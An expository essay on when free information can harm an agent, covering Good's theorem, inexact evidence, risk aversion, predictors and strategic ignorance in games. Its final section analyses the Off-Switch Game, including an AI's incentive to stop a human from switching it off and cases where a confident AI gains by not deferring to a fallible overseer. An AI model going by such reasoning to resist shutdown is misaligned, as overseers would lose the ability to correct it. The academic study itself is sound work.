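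In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) reply that the summary isn't free in Good's sense, because knowing the villain changes what reading the novel is worth. This seems right, and the loss of 3 should count like any other loss, but it is easy to miss. As Schwarz points out, the reader's enjoyment depends on whether she knows who the villain is, not on who it is. If she supposes that the butler did it, the novel still looks as good as before. An agent that considers only what the answer might be, and not the effect of knowing it, will overestimate the value of asking.

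### When the evidence is inexact

Good also assumes that the agent learns exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive results. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow doubt that perception always works this way. They use Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance reveals its position only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, the agent learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. If it points to 52, the agent learns that it points to 51, 52 or 53. Both pieces of evidence are true when the hand points to 52 or 53, so they aren't mutually exclusive.

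Suppose the agent considers all positions equally likely. It can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays 100 cents if the number is odd, or 60 cents for one that pays 100 cents if the number is even. Without looking, it values each ticket at 50 cents and buys neither. If it looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions it can't rule out are even. It therefore buys the "even" ticket, expecting to gain 6.7 cents, and loses 60 because 53 is odd. When the number is even, it buys the "odd" ticket for the same reason and also loses 60. The agent can work out in advance that it is certain to lose 60 cents if it looks.

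The agent can't work out afterwards exactly what its evidence is. If it knew that its evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", it could infer that the hand was at 53, since no other position produces that evidence. But then it could read the clock precisely, which it can't. Ahmed and Salow conclude that an agent may have evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is.

One might object that such an agent wouldn't know which ticket it preferred. The paper answers with a variant in which the agent gets a slightly longer look at odd numbers, enough to identify them exactly, but can't tell that the look was longer. It then favours "odd" whatever the position, and knows that it will. Always buying the "odd" ticket still loses 10 cents on average.

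A glance should arguably leave the agent most confident in the middle position. The example allows this, with suitable ticket prices, as long as each neighbouring position gets a probability above 1/4. The agent could have these probabilities if its many past guesses of such positions at a glance had been right one time in three and never wrong by more than one step. If it instead gave the middle position a probability of 0.8, it would buy the right ticket.

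The clock example also shows a gap in the proof from Jensen's inequality. The agent's possible beliefs after looking average to its belief beforehand, and it expects to gain after every look, but whenever it gives "even" a probability of two thirds, "even" is false. Ordinary noise doesn't have this effect. Suppose a camera reports the true position or either neighbour, each with probability one third. After a report of 53, "even" again has a probability of two thirds, but it is true two thirds of the time, and the ticket gains 6.7 cents on average. An agent in a POMDP always knows which signal it received, so the clock example doesn't undermine Good's theorem there.

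An agent whose perception does resemble the clock can rationally refuse to look, but only before certain choices. In Pettigrew's version, which has 12 positions, an agent that looks will always win a prize for correctly saying whether the hand is in the range 1 to 6 or 7 to 12, but will never win one for correctly saying whether the number is odd or even.

He also reports a possible remedy from Miriam Schoenfield, who showed that the best updating plan in such cases is to condition on having received the evidence. At the clock, this would reveal the exact position. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that can't tell what its evidence is could follow this plan.

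### When the agent will misuse the evidence

An agent may also mishandle clear evidence. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will say "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, he will say "teal or ochre". A gamble gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Its expected value is −1/3, so an agent that doesn't ask the owner will decline it.

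An agent that asks and takes the answer at face value will give teal a probability of 1/2 whatever it hears, and will accept the gamble. Asking therefore lowers its expected value, calculated beforehand, from 0 to −1/3. This loss comes from how the agent interprets the answer. An agent that took account of how the owner chooses his words would know that "teal or ochre" meant ochre, so it would gamble only after the other answer, and asking would be worth 1/3.

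An agent can foresee mistakes of this kind. Suppose the agent in the one-shot tiger problem knows that it will again trust 65 per cent hearing as if it were 85 per cent, and so lose 14.7 on average by opening a door after two agreeing growls. Two free growls agree with probability 0.545, so they are worth about −8.0 to this agent. It should refuse them and leave for a payoff of 0, although its underlying problem is overconfidence. Bradley and Steele compare this kind of planning to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he can't control what he will do when he hears the sirens.

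Pettigrew surveys several conditions that an agent's later beliefs might have to meet before it can safely accept evidence. One is that its present belief be a weighted average of the beliefs it might come to hold. The handkerchief example violates this condition, because the probability of teal is 1/3 now and will be 1/2 after either answer. Whenever an agent violates it, there is some choice before which the agent should refuse the evidence. But meeting the condition isn't enough to make evidence safe to accept, because the clock example meets it and the evidence there is still unsafe.

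Kevin Dorst and his colleagues found that evidence is welcome before every choice if and only if the agent meets a condition called Total Trust. For any quantity and any threshold, if the agent supposes that its later expectation of the quantity will be at least the threshold, its current expectation on that supposition must also be at least the threshold. The clock fails this test because, if the agent supposes that it will later give "even" a probability of at least two thirds, it should now give "even" a probability of zero on that supposition.

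For a particular choice, evidence can be useful even if it is always false. Pettigrew imagines four equally likely states in which a gamble yields 1, 2, −1 and −1. In either of the first two states, the agent receives false evidence that it is in the other, and likewise for the last two. It then gambles exactly when the gamble is profitable, which raises its expected value from 0.25 to 0.75.

### Agents that avoid risk

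All of these agents maximise expected utility according to their current beliefs. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more general theory, in which the weight of an outcome depends on both its probability and its rank among the gamble's possible outcomes. A cautious agent gives extra weight to worse outcomes. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that an agent should sometimes refuse evidence because the risk of being misled outweighs the possible gains.

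We can see how this happens in a lottery based on a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. The agent holds one of 100 tickets, with equal chances of each, and must choose between two options:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Risky option | Nothing | \$5 million | \$1 million |

Suppose prizes of nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. An expected-utility maximiser takes the risky option, which is worth $0.10\times2+0.89\times1=1.09$, over the safe one, which is worth 1.

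A cautious agent might instead start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. The risky option gives at least \$1 million with probability 0.99 and \$5 million with probability 0.10, so for this agent it is worth

$$0+0.99^2\times1+0.10^2\times1=0.9901.$$

The safe option is still worth 1, so the cautious agent takes it.

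Now suppose the agent can find out for free whether its ticket number is above 11. If it is, both options pay \$1 million. If it isn't, the risky option gives a 10 in 11 chance of \$5 million, which is worth $(10/11)^2\times2\approx1.65$, so the agent will take it. Whatever its ticket, the agent will therefore end up with the risky option's prize. Judged beforehand, this is worth 0.9901, less than the 1 it can get by staying ignorant. The agent should refuse the information and would give up to 0.0099 in utility to avoid it.

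Unlike the agents in the clock and handkerchief examples, this one forms no mistaken belief. If tickets 12 to 100 paid nothing under either option, the same rule would favour the risky option, scoring it 0.02 against 0.0121 for the safe one. Many people also choose the safe option in the original case and the risky one in this case, but an expected-utility maximiser cannot strictly prefer both choices, whatever utilities it assigns to the prizes.

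Critics object that someone could exploit such an agent by charging it to withhold information. Ahmed and Salow set out several replies. Such exploiters hardly exist, and the agent could avoid them. The agent also may not be wasting its money, because it knew that it would switch after learning the news and so could never have had the safe option then.

The second reply assumes that the agent can't stick to a plan, but Edward McClennen argues that a rational agent can. A resolute agent would decide on the safe option, look at the information and take the safe option anyway, so it would have no reason to pay to avoid the information.

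Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, but Buchak disputes this in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. The argument from risk aversion is probably the best case for rational ignorance in a single agent, but it will persuade only those who accept that an agent may care about risk in this way and may also be unable to commit itself to a plan.

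### Agents with imprecise probabilities

The standard theory also assumes that an agent gives every possibility an exact probability. Some philosophers think that an agent with little evidence should instead hold a set of probability functions, one for each view it can't rule out.

Bradley and Steele describe two urns, each containing ten marbles. The agent knows that ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but knows nothing about how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will be drawn from. The agent may accept a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

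However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is 1/2, so the bet is worth $0.5\times3-0.5\times1=1$. If the agent learns that the marble will come from the first urn, which may contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1 and the value of the bet from −1 to 3. The same is true for the second urn. Statisticians call this widening "dilation".

The agent's next choice depends on its decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, it chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value. If it learns which urn the marble will come from, it declines the bet, because the worst case is −1 for betting and 0 for declining. If it doesn't learn this, it bets and expects 1. It would therefore pay any sum below 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

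Yet learning is the better choice under each probability function in the set, taken by itself. Someone certain that all the black marbles are in the first urn would bet if the marble came from there and decline otherwise, for an expected value of 1.5. Bradley and Steele compare the set to a committee. Each member would want the information if they could choose alone afterwards, but may reject it because the committee will make the choice and will always decline the bet.

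The authors prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member of the committee ranks some other option above it. Under this rule, the agent may either bet or decline after learning which urn it is. The member who is certain that the black marbles are all in the first urn can't predict what the committee will do, and so values learning at −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on the committee's choice for each urn. Paying a small sum $\delta$ to stay ignorant is worth $1-\delta$, which falls inside this range, so the rule permits both learning and paying to stay ignorant.

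Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires an agent to refuse free evidence, although it sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid it. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better. Gamma-maximin does worse, and the refusal it recommends looks more like a defect in the rule than a good reason to stay ignorant. The agent could plan to take the bet whichever urn it heard named, and that plan would still be worth 1 when judged beforehand.

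Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* uses dilation to attack the common view that free information can harm an agent only in games with other players. His agent gives Germany a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of winning the next World Cup. Someone tosses a fair coin. The agent can accept a certain loss of €0.50 or take a bet. The bet wins €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if neither happens, and otherwise loses €1.

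Before learning how the coin landed, the agent gives the first option exactly even odds and values it at 0. If the coin landed heads, the option wins only if Germany does, so its worst-case value is $0.1-0.9=-0.80$. The worst-case value is the same if the coin landed tails. An agent using gamma-maximin will therefore choose to lose €0.50 after either result, so it should refuse to learn how the coin landed.

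The title suggests more than the example shows, because a Bayesian with a single prior would still want to hear the result. If she gave Germany a probability of 0.9, the first option would be worth €0.80 to her after heads and −€0.80 after tails, so after tails she would take the loss of €0.50 instead. She would average €0.15 by hearing the result, compared with 0 if she didn't. In this example, only agents that combine a set of priors with the gamma-maximin rule would rather not hear it.

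### Making an act depend on a fact

Ahmed and Salow propose a principle, Conditionality, that holds in both the clock and lottery cases. A rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free, even if it doesn't learn the answer. For instance, the agent might instruct a computer to detect what a coin is made of and place a different bet for each material. The agent can always tell the computer to place the same bet whatever the material, so having the computer can't leave the agent worse off. The proof requires only that the agent can rank its acts consistently on a numerical scale, which Buchak's cautious agent can do.

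In the lottery, the cautious agent would tell the computer to take the safe option whatever the ticket number. If it learned about the number and then chose for itself, it would take the risky option. Learning before choosing is as good as giving instructions in advance only if the agent will later choose what it would have instructed.

This also qualifies the claim that information is power. Tarsney's argument that free information never shrinks the set of attainable lotteries assumes the agent can carry out any strategy. The safe option is still available after the cautious agent learns about its ticket, so by his measure the agent has lost no power. But the agent is worse off by the standards it held before learning, because it will use that power in a way it disapproved of then.

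### When a predictor has already responded

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent's choice is not evidence about the hidden state. This assumption can fail if someone has already predicted what the agent will do. Schwarz describes a psychologist who has put \$1 in one of two boxes, choosing the one she thinks the agent would take if it had no evidence about them. A bystander offers the agent a note that has a 0.9 probability of naming the box with the money. If the psychologist is reliable, an agent that doesn't read the note gets \$1, while one that reads and follows it expects only \$0.90.

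Good's formula gives the opposite answer. Without the note, it values each particular box at \$0.50, since the agent can't tell which one contains the money, so the note appears to add \$0.40. The formula does not account for the agent's unprompted choice being a better indicator of where the money is than the note.

Looking can also give an agent evidence about itself. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put \$1 into a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window to see if it is raining, and \$2 into a white box if she didn't. Before deciding whether to look, the agent thinks the two equally likely, so it values the black box at \$0.50 and the white box at \$1. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box. If it looks, it will conclude that she expected this and take the black box. The weather doesn't affect the payoffs, so the expected loss from looking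 comes entirely from what the agent infers from its own decision to look.

These two calculations assume causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. Schwarz also gives an example that uses evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take just an opaque box, or both that box and a clear box that contains \$1,000. A reliable predictor has put \$1 million into the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the box is full.

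Suppose the agent may first look inside the opaque box, and the predictor has taken account of how the agent would respond. Once the agent knows what the box contains, it will take both boxes, because doing so pays \$1,000 more whatever is inside. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. An evidential agent should therefore refuse to look, since looking reduces its expected payoff from about \$1 million to about \$1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so looking doesn't reduce its expected payoff.

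Pettigrew reports a theorem by Michael Nielsen which implies that agents who follow evidential decision theory can't always value free evidence, while agents who follow certain forms of causal decision theory always do. This doesn't contradict Schwarz's causal examples, because Nielsen compares learning with the best particular act available without it. In the case of the note, that act would be worth only \$0.50, although the agent can expect \$1 from whichever box it will in fact take.

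A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging makes learning harmful in a similar way. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent \$10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5\times10{,}000-0.5\times100=4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, paying just loses it \$100. An agent that updates on this news will refuse, and the predictor will know that it would have refused, so it gets nothing after heads either.

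Updateless decision theorists conclude that the agent should pay. They think an agent should follow the policy that was best by its beliefs before it received any evidence, and use what it learns only to tell which part of the policy applies. Such an agent could also look inside the opaque box safely. It would take only that box whatever it saw, and the predictor would foresee this and fill the box. Learning was harmful in these two cases only because the agent would later abandon its policy, which an updateless agent doesn't do.

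Critics answer that a policy can be good to have even though some of the acts it requires are irrational. An agent that knows the coin landed tails would be giving away \$100 for a reward it knows it will never receive. They also ask why the agent's beliefs before the toss should have more authority than its better-informed current ones. Updateless theorists reply that agents who pay can expect to do better on average, but that average is taken before the toss, and the two sides disagree about whether to judge the act from that point. They can still agree that an agent that expects to update would do best to settle its answer before the predictor examines it, without ever learning how the coin lands.

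## Strategic ignorance: when being known to know does harm

Knowledge can harm its holder in everyday life, even without a predictor who can tell in advance what he will do, because other people respond to what they think he knows. A buyer offers less for a used car if she thinks the dealer has found faults in it that she can't see. Good's theorem doesn't apply to the dealer's inspection because it covers only signals that leave the value of each action's outcomes unchanged, and offering the car for sale is worth less to him once his customers know that he has inspected it.

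*On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* attributes the difference to competitors being part of an agent's environment. They may change what they do when the agent investigates something else there. Wheeler quotes the game theorist Martin Osborne's point that a lone decision-maker can always ignore information, but a player in a game may be worse off for having it if the other players know that she has it.

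### A card-guessing game

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, illustrate this with a game they credit to Bruno Bassan and his co-authors. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Anna names a colour, and Ben names one after hearing hers. If they name the same colour, each gets 2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets 0.

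If neither has seen the card, Ben can repeat Anna's colour and get 2, or contradict her and get 3 on average, since he will be right half the time. He contradicts her, and Anna also gets 3 on average.

Now suppose Ben knows that Anna has seen the card, though he hasn't seen it himself. If there were any chance that he would contradict her, she would do best to name the true colour, since a contradiction would then bring her 6 instead of 0. But if she names the true colour, Ben gets nothing by contradicting her, so he repeats it and each gets 2. This happens in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own.

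Anna would be better off if she could forget the colour she saw and guess at random. But Ben has no reason to believe that she would ignore what she saw. If he did believe it, he would contradict her, and she could then get 6 by naming the true colour.

If Anna looks in secret and Ben suspects nothing, he contradicts her as usual. She names the true colour, gets 6 and leaves him with 0. The full set of cases is:

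| Who has seen the card | Anna expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Anna, and Ben knows it | 2 | 2 |
| Anna, and Ben doesn't suspect it | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 |
| Both, and both know it | 2 | 2 |

Looking openly reduces Anna's payoff by 1 if Ben hasn't seen the card, but raises it by 1 if he has.

Ben doesn't have to be sure that Anna has looked. Suppose he puts the probability that she has at $r$. He expects her to name the true colour if she has looked and to guess at random if she hasn't. Her colour is then right with probability $(1+r)/2$, so contradicting her is worth $3(1-r)$ to him. He stops contradicting her once $r$ exceeds one third.

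Anna therefore gains nothing by refusing to look if Ben can't see her refuse. If she could look secretly and for free, she would do so whenever he might name the other colour. Ben can work this out, so he repeats her colour and each gets 2. She would pay up to 1 to have someone seal the card in an envelope while Ben watched.

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game he isn't playing. They measure his power by which outcomes he can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information. In the card game, a maven who knew the colour could charge each player up to 1 for not telling Anna the colour in front of Ben.

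*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of games in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only a player who doesn't, or harms both. Borm (1988) considers two-person conflicts in which one player learns something about a chance event. He shows that the informed and uninformed players can rank different types of information in any way the definitions allow.

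Awaya and Krishna (2026) study a two-player version of the games that economists use to model bank runs and currency attacks. One player knows the underlying conditions perfectly and the other knows very little, but in some circumstances the poorly informed player has the higher expected payoff. This compares two players in the same game, so it doesn't by itself prove that the informed player would do better knowing less.

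### Lost insurance and lost trade

Jack Hirshleifer described one source of harm in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). People can insure one another only while they don't know who will suffer the loss. Suppose the weather ruins exactly one of two farmers' crops each year, and each farmer is equally likely to lose. A full harvest is worth 10 to a farmer, half a harvest 8 and no harvest 0. If they agree in advance to split the surviving crop, each is sure of 8, compared with an average of 5 on their own.

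A reliable public forecast prevents this agreement if it comes before the farmers have committed to it. The farmer whose crop will survive would lose 2 by sharing, so she refuses, and each farmer's expected value falls from 8 to 5. A forecast does no harm after they have signed a binding contract. An early forecast might still be worth having if it also helped the farmers save the threatened crop.

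The agreement also fails if only one farmer sees the forecast and the other knows he has seen it. He would offer to share only if his own crop was going to fail. She can infer from his offer that it will, so she turns him down.

Wheeler describes the same problem in George Akerlof's market for used cars, where buyers who fear paying a high price for a bad car may refuse to buy. Dealers have revived the trade by certifying their cars and offering warranties. Wheeler adds that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also revive it.

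The harm in the card game also comes from a lost trade. Anna and Ben get 6 between them if they name different colours and only 4 if they name the same one. Naming different colours amounts to a fair bet that benefits both, but Ben won't bet against someone who has seen the card.

### Lost commitment and exposure to threats

Ignorance can also make someone trustworthy by removing a temptation. Wheeler presents an example from Osborne as a payoff table, which fits the following story. A householder can take in a lodger or leave her spare room empty. The lodger can pay his rent, or he can break open one of two drawers and disappear. One drawer contains money, but he doesn't know which.

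If he moves in and pays rent, each gets 2. If he breaks open the right drawer, he gets 3 and she gets 0, and if he chooses the wrong one, both get 0. While he doesn't know where the money is, theft is worth 1.5 to him on average, so he prefers to pay rent and she takes him in. If she knows that he has found out, she can tell he would take the money, so she leaves the room empty, which is worth 1 to her. In Osborne's example, the second player gets at most 1.5 when informed, instead of 2.

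The lodger could promise not to steal, but she had reason to believe him only because he did not know which drawer to open.

The damaging information may concern another player's move rather than a hidden fact about the world. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that if moving first is an advantage, the player who moves second is worse off for seeing the first move. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If neither sees the other's output before choosing its own, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If the first firm knows that the second will see its output, it produces 6 units, because the second will then do best to produce only 3. The first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned when it could not see the first firm's output.

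*Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that almost any game can have a negative marginal value of information unless there are restrictions on how the game may change.

Knowledge can also make someone worth threatening. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) argues that a bargainer can gain by giving up options or by being out of reach when a threat arrives. A robber has reason to threaten a shop assistant who knows the combination of the safe, but not one he is sure doesn't know it. Some shops therefore put up signs saying that the staff can't open the safe. An assistant may be in the greatest danger if the robber wrongly believes she knows the combination, since she can't give him what he wants.

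In some games, an agent can avoid the harm by committing to how it will receive information. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) examines games in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. Learning some facts beforehand may leave the receiver worse off, even if she has only two actions. A companion paper finds that this can't happen in simple two-action games if she can commit in advance to a rule that determines which signal she gets from each message.

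### Keeping information from a future self

The other player can be the agent's own later self, if that self will have different preferences. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti studied people who always give extra weight to the present. Such a person may therefore want her later self to resist something she knows that self will want to do.

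Suppose a woman will be able to smoke tomorrow. Smoking would give her pleasure worth 3 but later do damage of either 4 or 12 to her health, with equal probability. Today she gives the pleasure and the damage equal weight, so she would rather not smoke in either case. Tomorrow she will give the damage only half as much weight. If she still doesn't know how large it is, she will count it as $0.5\times8=4$, which is more than 3, and abstain. But if she has learned that it is only 4, she will count it as 2 and smoke.

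By her standards today, that cigarette is worth $3-4=-1$. She has an even chance of hearing the tempting news, so learning the truth is worth −0.5. If the smaller damage were 1 instead of 4, she would be right to smoke on hearing the news, and the information would be worth 1. She has a reason to avoid the news only if it would tempt her to smoke when, by her standards today, she shouldn't. Like Odysseus, she is planning around her own later behaviour, but her future self wouldn't be making a mistake by its own standards.

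### An experiment on avoiding knowledge of others' payoffs

People also avoid learning how their choices affect others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). In their baseline condition, each chooser could either take \$6 and leave another participant \$1, or give both of them \$5. Of the 19 choosers, 74 per cent took the equal split.

In another condition, option A still gave the chooser \$6 and option B \$5, but a coin toss had determined whether the other participant's payoffs were \$1 and \$5, as before, or the reverse. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 choosers, 44 per cent didn't click. When the payoffs matched the baseline, only about 38 per cent of choosers took the equal split.

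Some of the 44 per cent who declined to find out the payoffs may have cared only about money and had no use for the information. But only 26 per cent of choosers in the baseline took the larger sum at the other person's expense, so some people who would have shared if they had known the payoffs probably preferred not to know. The samples were small, though, and since the payoffs were hidden by default, some people may just not have bothered to click.

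The refusals have at least two possible explanations, and the numbers don't distinguish between them. Some choosers may have foreseen that they would feel obliged to give up a dollar, much as the smoker foresees being tempted. Others may have wanted to think of themselves as fair, in which case their utility depended on their own beliefs and Good's theorem didn't apply.

### When more information cannot hurt

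In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the game is finite, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain expected payoff, whatever the opponent does, and neither can expect more against good play. A player who learns more can still use her old strategy. It guarantees the same expected payoff even if her opponent knows what she has learned, so learning more can't lower the payoff she can guarantee.

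This argument doesn't help Anna, because she was never guaranteed the 3. As long as Ben hasn't seen the card, she can be sure of 2 by guessing at random, and that is still true after she looks. In any game, information that only one player receives can't lower the expected payoff she can guarantee herself. Any loss must come from the part of her payoff that depended on how others chose to treat her.

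Marcin Pęski discovered the exact condition under which a player does at least as well with one arrangement of signals, $\mu$, as with another, $\nu$, in every finite zero-sum game. As Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel state it, this happens if and only if adding noise to her own signals in $\mu$ can produce the same arrangement as adding noise to her opponent's signals in $\nu$. If the players' signals are independent given the state, the condition is that, in Blackwell's order, her own signal is at least as informative in $\mu$ as in $\nu$ and her opponent's is no more informative. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend the result to games with a continuum of signals and actions. Bassan and colleagues warn that the players must also hold common beliefs, and that even a small departure from this assumption or from a zero-sum game can make a player reject information.

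Even when having information can't hurt a player, using it may reveal it to an opponent. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) study this problem experimentally in strictly competitive games. Suppose only one of two mountain passes is open, and it stays open. Each day a smuggler tries one pass while a guard watches one, and the smuggler gains 1 if he chooses the open pass and the guard is at the other. The guard learns each evening which pass the smuggler tried, but not whether it was open. Over a single day, knowing which pass is open raises the smuggler's expected gain from 1/4 to 1/2. But if he uses this knowledge every day, the guard will soon know where to wait. Over a very long period, the smuggler can do little better than choosing at random, for an average of about 1/4 a day.

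More information also can't hurt players who all receive the same payoff and coordinate on the best plan, because they could plan to ignore it. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) proved that one arrangement of signals is always at least as good for such players as a second if and only if the second is a "coordinated garbling" of the first. A coordinated garbling adds noise to each player's signal separately, though a shared random draw may first determine which kinds of noise to add. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to a model of AI shutdown.

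The noise must be added to each player's signal separately. Suppose Anna sees a card, Ben sees nothing, and both win if Ben names the card's colour. A machine that scrambled their signals together could pass Anna's signal to Ben, and both players would do better than with the original signals.

Information can also do harm when acting on it breaks coordination. Suppose two friends have arranged to meet at a café, which is worth 2 to each. Meeting in the park would be worth 3 if it was sunny and 0 if it wasn't, both equally likely, and missing each other is worth 0. If only one of them sees the forecast, they should still meet at the café. But if she forgets that her friend hasn't seen it and goes to the park when it is sunny, the expected payoff falls from 2 to 1. Garber and colleagues prove that a similar loss is possible when a person acts on her own information and ignores what her partner's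 actions reveal.

If nobody else knows that an expected-utility maximiser has a piece of information, it can't hurt her through other people's reactions, since they behave as they would have anyway. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objects to comparing the equilibrium of a game in which a player is informed with that of a separate game in which she isn't. If both situations are part of one larger game, making only her information finer can't leave her worse off in equilibrium.

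The card game in which Anna has looked with probability $r$ shows this. When $r$ is below one third, she gets 6 if she has looked and 3 if she hasn't. When $r$ is above one third, she gets 2 either way. For any given $r$, she never does worse by having looked, but she does worse if $r$ rises above one third. Neyman's point is sound, but it doesn't help an agent that has to learn in public, because that agent can't change what it knows without also changing what others believe it knows.

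Olivier Gossner's *Comparison of Information Structures* (2000) gives two conditions under which one arrangement of signals supports every equilibrium behaviour that another supports, whatever the game. First, each player must be able to convert her own signal into one from the other arrangement, with the right joint probabilities. Second, her original signal must give her no further information about the others' signals, or about the state if payoffs depend on it. The second condition fails once Anna has looked at the card. She can act as if she had seen nothing, but she still knows the colour, so the equilibrium in which Ben contradicts her disappears.

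### Power among agents who respond

Tarsney's argument that free information never shrinks the set of attainable lotteries assumes that the consequences of each action stay the same, but Ben's response changes them. Before Anna looks, he always contradicts her, so exactly one of them is right, with even odds as to which. Once he knows that she has looked, he repeats her colour, so she can choose whether both are right or both are wrong. She can therefore no longer attain the only lottery that was available to her before.

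By Tarsney's looser definition, which lets us relabel outcomes, Anna has gained power. Before, she could attain only an even lottery over two outcomes, and now she can attain any lottery over two outcomes. If we give the four outcomes independent uniform utilities and keep Ben's behaviour fixed, her average optimal value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it did for the agent that learned how its two levers were wired. But if Anna wants money, she loses 1. If she wanted both of them to be right, she would gain, even if Ben knew what she wanted. If she wanted both to be wrong, she would gain only as long as Ben kept assuming that she wanted money, because otherwise he would contradict her.

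When other agents can see who has information, having it can therefore leave an agent worse off given its goal, even though information never lowers what the agent can guarantee for itself and can raise its power averaged over many goals. Whether the agent should seek information or prove that it has none depends on what the others believe it knows. In a game where neither player has seen the card, Anna should pay up to 3 to look without Ben suspecting it. If he already expects her to look, she should pay up to 1 to prove that she hasn't.

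## Information held by an AI system and by the people who can switch it off

More information can't hurt players who share a payoff and coordinate on the best plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI system and a human overseer as two such players, to find out when the AI would let her switch it off. An AI with almost any goal seems to have a reason to stop her, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. But if its goal is to do what she wants, and she knows what that is better than it does, her decision about the switch gives it useful information.

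### The off-switch game

The AI is considering a single action, which is worth $u$ to the human. She knows $u$ and the AI doesn't, but both receive the same payoff. The AI has three options:

- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, for a payoff of $u$.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then lets it act, for a payoff of $u$, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

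A rational human lets the AI act only when the action's value $u$ is positive, so deferring has expected value $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$. An AI that doesn't defer must make the same choice whatever $u$ is, so its expected value is at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$. By Jensen's inequality, deferring is never worse.

Suppose $u$ is +3 or −2 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI defers to the human, it gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. Deferring is worth 1 more than acting at once. This difference is the value of the human's information, and it comes entirely from the cases in which she prevents a loss of 2.

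Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. The AI doesn't have to learn $u$ before the decision, because the human uses the information on its behalf. Deferring is strictly better whenever the AI thinks $u$ could be either positive or negative, however confident it is that the action is good.

This depends on the human's choice being related to $u$. If the AI were switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.25, and the AI would do better to act at once.

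### A human who makes mistakes

A human who sometimes presses the switch at the wrong time provides less useful information. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whatever $u$ is, deferring is worth $1.5-2.5e$. The AI should defer only if she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. An AI that is already 90 per cent sure that $u$ is +3 should defer only if she is wrong less than about 7 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent the limit is about 0.7 per cent. An AI that is certain of $u$ gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer and loses by deferring to one who makes mistakes.

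Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

They also consider a human who is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. If the AI's belief about $u$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

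$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

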